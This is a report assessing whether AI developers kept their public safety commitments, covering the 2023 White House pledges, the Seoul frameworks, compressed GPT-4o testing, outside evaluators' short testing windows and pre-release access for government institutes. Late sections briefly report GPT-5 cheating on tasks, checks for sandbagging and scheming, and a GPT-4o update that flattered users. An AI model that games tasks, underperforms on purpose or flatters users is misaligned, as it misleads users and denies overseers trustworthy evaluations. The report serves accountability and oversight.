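# Documented breaches and shortfalls in AI developers' safety commitments

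## What developers promised and what counts as breaking a promise

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have made public commitments about safety. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, guard the models against theft and hold back a model if they cannot make it safe enough. These commitments are called voluntary because no law required them when the companies made them. The companies negotiated some of them with governments and wrote others themselves.

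Whether a company has kept a promise depends a good deal on how the company worded it. A developer that says it "will" publish a report with each new model has made a stronger commitment than one that says it "aims" to. A promise with a date is also easy to check.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a common list of commitments. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to a White House fact sheet that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

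The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, five of which are fairly definite. The companies commit to red-teaming all major public releases of new models within scope, which means having testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of them. They will publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they ran and the results of adversarial testing. They will give access to unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, only to staff whose jobs require it. They will offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws, or add their AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. They will develop watermarks or provenance data, meaning information in or attached to a file that records how it was made, for AI-generated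 sound and images. The other three commitments are looser. The companies will "work toward" sharing information on risks with governments and each other, "prioritize" research on societal risks, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments has a deadline, though the administration said the companies were making them "immediately". Their scope is less clear. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the drafters listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model released since. If it means the time of each release, they cover only a model more powerful than everything already on the market, and a company that releases the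 second-best model doesn't have to report on it. The list of named models supports the first reading, but nothing in the document rules out the second.

The companies also "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. This provision does not expressly allow any signatory to leave earlier.

### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

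On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the next round of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had a deadline. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists all seven companies from the first White House group, and Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven had signed neither list in 2023: xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained further names on 7 February 2025, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

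The signatories "undertake" to develop and deploy their models responsibly, and to show how they do it by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model abilities would be dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Under the Seoul text, each framework must set thresholds, the levels at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and explain how the company chose them. The companies also promise to assess whether a model has crossed or is nearing a threshold, and they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

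That last clause is the strongest in the document, and the UK government put it near the top of its press release, as a promise to stop where "the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The promise is narrower than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". Companies may also withhold details from disclosure if releasing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. No one outside the company is assigned to decide whether this exception applies.

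Some companies had frameworks before Seoul. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. The frameworks differ in rigour, but Gallagher observes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that they each set out tiers of risk and the measures the company must take when a model reaches a tier. Gallagher writes from the position of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies and openly criticises how companies have applied them.

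A framework of this kind is an unusual promise because the company drafts the terms, runs the tests, judges the results and can revise the document whenever it likes. The framework is usually far more detailed than anything the company signed with a government, so it is also where outsiders can most often check a specific sentence against what the company did.

### The White House accord of September 2026

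The most recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord follows the format of the 2023 promise, but with fewer companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023 and at Seoul, are not among them.

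The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", described in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. First, each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them from breaking into computer systems. Second, an internal team is to check that the controls work, and third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to do the same. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors is to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems get fixed.

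It is less clear how firmly the companies bound themselves. In Mascellino's paraphrase, companies "should" establish these layers, while ANI's reporter wrote that they "must". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to possible future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

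The September text also had no dates. The companies' meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026 produced five deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes parts of the White House statement, and the quoted verbs vary in strength.

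| Due | Promised act | Verb in the Reuters report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | "committed to" |
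| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

As of early December 2026, none of these duties has fallen due, so no company can have broken one yet. A company will have missed a deadline if it has no auditor under contract on 1 January, but if its board committee has not met by the end of January, it can reply that it aimed to. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore hire one on time and wait a long while for a finding without breaking its promise.

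### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Between the Seoul summit and the 2026 accord, legislators took the companies' frameworks and built law on top of them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Gallagher summarises them, require frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and to follow it. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. The content of the framework remains largely the company's own. What the law adds is that a company which writes a rule for itself under one of these regimes, and then ignores the rule, may have a regulator to answer to as well as its critics. (Penalties under SB 53 stop at $1 million per violation.)

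The duty applies to a particular document, and a company has some say in which one. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the statute and left its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy out of that framework. Gallagher considers the compliance document much less substantial because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding measures to them. If that is right, two statements by the same company on the same subject can have quite different legal weight, and anyone alleging a violation has to know which document the statement comes from.

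Gallagher thinks this design is a weakness because a company can satisfy the law by writing an easy rule and keeping it. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, has said that leaving the content open is arguably a strength of SB 53, since the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set good standards in a statute. Both accept that companies under these regimes now have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks.

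### A test in five steps

The promises come in enough shapes that it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. *Who promised what, and to whom?* A commitment binds the companies that signed it and not everyone active in the same market. xAI, for instance, appears in neither of the 2023 White House lists, so those commitments cannot convict it of anything, though the Seoul text can. Names also shift. Musk signed the 2026 accord for xAI, and the White House statement of December lists SpaceX. As for the other party, the White House and Seoul commitments each had a government on the receiving end, while a company's framework speaks to the public at large.

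2. *How firm is the wording?* "Will", "commit" and "undertake" promise a result. "Intend" reports a plan. "Aim" and "work toward" promise an effort, which a company can make and still fail. The object of the verb matters as much as the verb. In *Transformer's AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted that the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important problems, such as users talking a model out of its safety rules. Those programmes technically met the commitment all the same, because the companies had promised a bounty programme without fixing what it had to cover.

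3. *What triggers the duty, and when does it fall due?* The trigger may be a date, a release or a test result. The Seoul deadline was a date, and a tight one for the four companies whose names went up in the week before the summit. The 2023 reporting commitment is triggered by the release of a significant model within scope, and the ambiguity over "current" frontier comes back here. A promise to halt at a threshold is triggered only if the company's own tests put the model over the line.

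4. *What did the developer do, and how good is the evidence?* A missing document is easy to establish, since anyone can look for it. A developer's admission is strong evidence that a lapse happened and weaker evidence that it was harmless. Anonymous insiders can be right, but outsiders can seldom check what they say. Silence is the hardest to read. Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC complained to Transformer that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what the testers were looking for. A company that published nothing may still have tested thoroughly, in which case it has broken a promise to report and kept a promise to test.

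5. *Did the developer change the text, with notice, before the duty fell due?* A change that comes first, and that the company openly identifies, alters what the company owes. A change that comes afterwards does not reach back and cure a missed duty.

The answers lead to one of six findings.

| Finding | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Breach | A promised act was due under the text then in force, and the developer did not do it. |
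| Shortfall | The developer did the act late, in part, or below the standard it had promised. |
| Disputed reading | The facts are largely agreed, but the developer and its critics read the promise differently. |
| Open revision | The developer changed the promise before the duty fell due and identified the change publicly. |
| Silent revision | The developer made a material change that its own account of the revision does not identify. |
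| Uncheckable promise | The wording, or the secrecy of the facts, leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the developer kept its word. |

The same episode can support more than one finding. A company might miss a deadline and then quietly delete it from its policy, which would be a breach followed by a silent revision.

Judgments are most likely to be unfair when the meaning of a commitment is disputed. Under the 2023 commitments, the companies "will ensure" that their red-teaming gives significant attention to, among other things, a model's capacity to copy itself. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. A Meta spokesperson agreed that the company ran no specific test for self-replication, but said it did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. The commitment lists self-replication separately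 from cyber capabilities, so the more natural reading is that it requires some attention to self-replication itself. Meta's reply is therefore weak but not absurd, and calling the episode a plain breach would obscure the dispute over what "significant attention" means.

### Whether a developer may release itself

The fifth step does not count an open revision as a breach, but some people would. A company might promise to halt under certain conditions, and others might make plans based on that promise. If the company then announces, in good time and with reasons, that the promise no longer holds, people could disagree about whether it has done anything wrong.

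One view is that a developer that changes its safety policy has not broken a promise. These are policies in a young field, and the companies mostly presented them that way. The Seoul signatories said their approaches "may evolve in the future" and undertook to explain changes publicly, so anyone who relied on the details had fair warning. Keeping a bad promise may also do harm. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has explained why, in February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause. In the account that Gallagher quotes, he says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a slowdown that would have been ruinous while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure, but a rule that tempts people to misread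 their own tests might be worse than a milder rule they can apply honestly.

The opposite answer is that ordinarily only the person who received a promise can waive it. Many people had received these promises. Two governments announced the Seoul commitments to the world, and legislators in California and New York designed statutes around frameworks that already existed. On this view, giving notice is courteous but does not amount to consent. The view also gains some support from the fact that the pressure companies now cite was foreseeable. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024, in a passage Gallagher also quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". A pledge to stop at a dangerous threshold was always going to be expensive when it applied. If that expense is a good enough reason to release a company from its pledge, it is hard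 to see what the pledge added to the company's ordinary judgement.

Whether a company can release itself from a commitment depends partly on the text. The Seoul commitments let a company change its approach to meeting the agreed outcomes, but not drop the outcomes themselves, and the first outcome includes the promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds. A signatory can therefore move a threshold, with reasons, more easily than it can abandon the promise to stop at one. By their own terms, the 2023 commitments last until there is regulation, so a company that abandons them sooner contradicts its stated intention. A company has a better case for releasing itself from a framework that no government negotiated. Anthropic, for example, was describing its approach to risk as "iterative" by 2024.

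People who disagree about whether a company can release itself from a promise could still agree that it should give notice. Those who rely on a promise need to know when it no longer holds, and a company that believes it is entitled to change its mind has no obvious reason to hide that it did. This report therefore separates open revisions from silent ones in its six findings. Readers who think only the recipient of a promise can release a company from it would also count the open revisions as failures.

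### Anthropic's lapses of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed for the first time how well it had followed its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and found what it called a small number of instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements". It reported them in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which also went up on a discussion forum as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic described three kinds of lapse:

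- It completed a set of evaluations three days later than scheduled.
- It had been unclear how and where staff should record changes to the placeholder evaluations, the provisional tests that the policy had started out with.
- In some evaluations, standard techniques might have drawn slightly better performance out of the model than the testers obtained.

Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

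The first steps of the test are easy to apply here because Anthropic made the promise itself, addressed it to the public, called the policy a commitment, and set a schedule for the evaluations. The late set of evaluations is a shortfall because Anthropic did the work, but after the due date. The record-keeping problem is harder to classify. If the policy did not specify how Anthropic should record a change, nobody, including Anthropic, can show that it recorded the change properly, and that part of the policy was closer to an uncheckable promise.

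The third lapse is probably the most important, because the policy works by comparing what a model can do with a threshold. A test that draws out less than the model's full ability makes the model look safer than it is, and a large enough error could place a dangerous model below the threshold. The lapse is a shortfall against any standard that asks for the model's best performance, but a minor one if the models were far below the thresholds at the time.

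Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal, but nobody outside the company could check this or whether its list of lapses was complete. There is no reason to doubt that the listed lapses happened, because the company had little to gain by inventing them. It also deserves some credit for disclosing them, since the public would otherwise never have heard about a three-day delay in an internal test. A company that reviews itself and publishes the result will tend to look worse on paper than one that does neither.

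The announcement also introduced a new version of the policy, effective 15 October 2024. The new version openly revised the commitments for later models, but it did not change the status of the lapses, which had happened under the old version.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing capacity, chiefly time on specialised chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan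 Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The verb was firm enough, but the promise is hard to judge at the third step because no one had fixed how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the first reading, OpenAI was far behind by May 2024. On the second, it may have been behind, but the sources did not give the share that the team received. On the third, very little was due yet, and the four years would not end until July 2027.

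None of these readings explains how OpenAI meant to deliver the remainder to a team that no longer existed. It could have spent the compute on similar research elsewhere in the company. The sources' account makes a serious shortfall likely, and Leike's posts under his own name give it some support. But outsiders could never have checked whether OpenAI kept the pledge as worded, because the July 2023 compute total needed to calculate the 20% was an internal figure.

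## Safety testing cut short before release

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework for safety, published the previous December. On 12 July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the framework's tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. A member of the company's testing team confirmed that the tests took one week. People at OpenAI disagreed about whether that was long enough.

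### What OpenAI had promised to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. Staff rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, before and after they add safeguards. OpenAI may release the model only if no rating after safeguards is above medium. The company said it would test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability, and that it would test for the "worst known case", which includes versions of the model trained for a particular misuse. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, then assesses the evidence and recommends what to do.

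OpenAI set no minimum length for the tests or for the advisory group's review. The company's leaders appoint the group's members, make the final decision and may decide without the group, though the board can overrule them. Independent auditors are supposed to check the evaluations, but only as often as the advisory group specifies, or when the leaders or the board ask. Under this text, leaders could test a model for one week and then ship it, provided that the tests took place and the ratings were low enough. OpenAI's White House pledge required red-teaming inside and outside the company and a published report, but it also set no minimum duration for the red-teaming.

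### The week before GPT-4o

Most of what the Post learned about the preparations came from a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who spoke anonymously and broadly defended the process. In April, realising that time would be tight, he talked to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

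A few weeks before the launch date, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited. Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. The testers then ran the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees.

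Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought. The preparedness representative thought the week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that it was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company had committed to allocating more time in future.

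The party invitations, the best-known detail of the story, may not prove much. Because it had a fallback plan, OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the last tests found, so it could plan a party without assuming that the newest version would pass. The short time given to the advisory group is more worrying, because the group was there to give the leaders a second opinion on the evidence, and the fallback plan was useful only if someone noticed a problem in time.

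### The senators' letter and the system card

On 22 July five senators sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a letter with twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, whether it would honour its 20% compute pledge, and how it planned to meet its White House commitments. They did not ask how long OpenAI had tested GPT-4o or what the advisory group had been able to review.

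OpenAI's reply was also general. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote on 31 July that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as NDTV (2024) reported, and that it would keep the 20% pledge over multiple years. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That could include any safety work at OpenAI, not just the disbanded Superalignment team's, although Altman presented it as what the company had said a year earlier.

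On 8 August two more members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, asked OpenAI about its safety reviews and its treatment of whistleblowers. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) reports that they cited a 2022 incident in which an unreleased version of GPT-4 was tested in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it.

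OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) the same day, 87 days after the launch. According to the card, the company ran the framework's evaluations throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The week that the Post described was presumably this final sweep. The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, which allowed the release.

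More than 100 outside red-teamers also tested successive versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June. Their work continued well past the May launch, but it concentrated on the voice features, and OpenAI had launched the model with text output only. METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test AI models, assessed it after the launch. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks. Apollo considered GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning gaming its controls in a way that leads to disaster.

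These results suggest that the hurried tests gave the right result for GPT-4o. They are weaker evidence that a week was enough time for testing, because a model with modest abilities would probably pass whether the testing was hasty or careful.

### What lawsuits and testimony added

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teens ChatGPT assisted death*, they allege that Altman chose 13 May because Google was launching its Gemini model the next day, and that the change compressed months of planned evaluation into seven days. Two complaints from June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026)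 and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also allege that Altman personally overruled the safety team.

Much of this depends on the Post's report. The employee whom both June complaints quote on the after-party and the failed process is the Post's anonymous source, so the complaints don't add a second witness to the week. The claims that OpenAI had planned months of tests, and that Altman overruled the people who wanted them, go further than the Post's report. If the plaintiffs can prove them, the haste would look more deliberate.

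The hurried tests also did not cover the kind of harm in the Raine case. The framework's evaluations dealt with four categories of catastrophic risk, and self-harm is not one of them. The outside red-teamers did look at self-harm, but the Post's story was not about their work. Running the framework's evaluations for longer might not have shown how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager.

Murati's testimony is better evidence because she gave it under oath and by name. In a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. That account doesn't link the episode to GPT-4o, but it makes it easier to believe that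 OpenAI's leaders sometimes treated safety reviews as an obstacle.

On this evidence, the May 2024 episode was not a breach, because OpenAI took every step it had promised. It ran the evaluations, the advisory group gave its rating, outsiders red-teamed the model, and a report eventually appeared. Whether the episode was a shortfall depends on how well the testers probed for the worst known case. OpenAI reported that it had used custom training "where relevant". Its own representative said the work was rushed, and outsiders cannot tell whether that mattered or what the testers would have done with another month.

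### Days instead of months

Held had put no figure on the promise of more time. Nine months later, on 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing times had become shorter. Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, with fewer resources than before, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. A current tester called the change reckless.

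The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two of their complaints. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for misuse such as the development of biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for instance, gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Testers also examined checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that the company goes on to change. A former technical employee called relying on them bad practice.

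OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no standard required tests of specially trained versions, and that it followed best practices in this area and disclosed what it did. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

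A company that releases a model every few months can't give each one the six months that GPT-4 had, and many new models are modest updates. But o3, which OpenAI was about to release, was a major one. The eight sources were anonymous, but METR supported part of their account on the record. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it tested o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time".

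In its reported response, OpenAI defended faster testing but did not claim that testers had received the extra time it promised in July 2024. By April 2025, it was arguing that it needed less time. Shortly afterwards, it revised its framework to rely on automated tests that could keep pace with frequent updates, supplemented by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Held had not specified a number of days or a particular test, so nobody can identify exactly when OpenAI broke the promise. If the eight sources are right, though, OpenAI fell short of what most people would take Held's words to mean.

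### How long outside evaluators have had

Developers and evaluators sometimes publish how long an outside group had access to a model for testing. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected these statements with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The list quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, and covers releases up to April 2026. Its entries for 2025 and 2026 include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

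| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release |
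| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

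Many models have no published testing window, so the table may not be typical of the industry. It also covers only the time outside testers had, and developers may have tested their models for longer.

Even so, the windows are short by the standard the European Union adopted in July 2025. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as saying that the increased access, along with better methods, had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

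The GPT-5 evaluation also counts in OpenAI's favour. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5, about two or three weeks with o3, and three weeks with GPT-5. OpenAI therefore gave this one evaluator more time in the year after its promise, though Held had been talking about the company's own testing. The shortest window in the table is the three working days Anthropic gave the UK institute with Claude Opus 4.6.

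OpenAI has since improved outsiders' access in other ways. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, which addresses the complaint about intermediate versions, and could read the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site assessments by METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. Evaluators who already work inside the company might depend less on the last week before a launch to do their testing.

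### What a short window can miss

Some dangers take a long time to find because nobody knows to look for them. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that, according to one person familiar with GPT-4's evaluation, testers discovered dangerous capabilities only two months in. The source is anonymous and the only one cited for this claim, but the account is plausible because a tester has to use the model, notice something odd and then design a test for it, which is hard to do in a week.

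Measuring known abilities also takes time. A model's score as an agent depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act in steps. METR tested o3 with only simple scaffolds and expected more effort to produce higher scores. Anthropic had reported a small lapse of the same kind in its own tests in 2024.

Sometimes a short testing window leads to no result at all. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, before the model's launch on 5 February. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment.

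Automation makes up for some of this. Once a company has built an automated test, it can run the test on every checkpoint, including the last one, and can run many tests at once. AI can also do work that would take people longer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR added that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

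Other tests need human participants and so take longer. To find out whether GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people, then questioned participants again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted. Automatic tests can also miss problems their designers didn't anticipate. In late April 2025, about two weeks after Heidecke defended the balance OpenAI had struck, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's evaluations had not caught the problem. Some human testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released the update because users in trials liked it. The company withdrew it a few days later.

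## Government testers and access before release

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI models around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, so both relied on companies to give access voluntarily. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told the summit that the companies had agreed to testing before release. The published text is much weaker, which matters for judging whether developers that later withheld models broke a promise.

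### The Bletchley text and the speech

Sunak had already announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety, although it was unclear what they would share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

The summit produced a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), on 2 November. The participants were ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies that included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that models should be tested before and after deployment. But no company committed to giving a model to anyone. The statement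 does not specify a deadline for access, a minimum testing period or what testers would receive.

The statement also leaves it to governments to ensure that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies were American, so under this wording the US government had the main responsibility for their models.

In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak described something firmer, a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes him calling the agreement "historic".

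Many readers would have taken this as a commitment, and Axios called it one in its headline, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). A more cautious news report, *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, described an agreement on the principle that developers and governments should assess models before and after deployment.

The companies may have promised more in private than in the statement, but the public evidence for such a promise comes from Sunak, whose government would have received the access, and not from the companies. The press release quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praising the new British institute. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither promised it access to a model.

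### What Politico found in April 2024

Five months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute access to models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a newsletter summary by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that used the story to argue for binding rules. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it beforehand.

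Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American regulations. Other people at the companies worried that testing could leak intellectual property or slow down releases. The newsletter does not attribute a reason to OpenAI by name.

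The Bletchley statement partly supports Meta's argument, because it made each government responsible for models developed in its own country. But it also called for governments to cooperate, and Computing (2024), a trade publication, reported that Britain and the United States had signed a memorandum on 1 April on testing language models. Leaving testing to the home government would also have left a gap that spring, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign testing agreements with the US institute until August.

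Clark's objection is plausible because the institute was new and still developing its tests. But Google DeepMind had managed to provide access, although its London headquarters may have made this easier. By 2025 Anthropic was giving the institute access too, so the difficulties were evidently temporary. Clark has since called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

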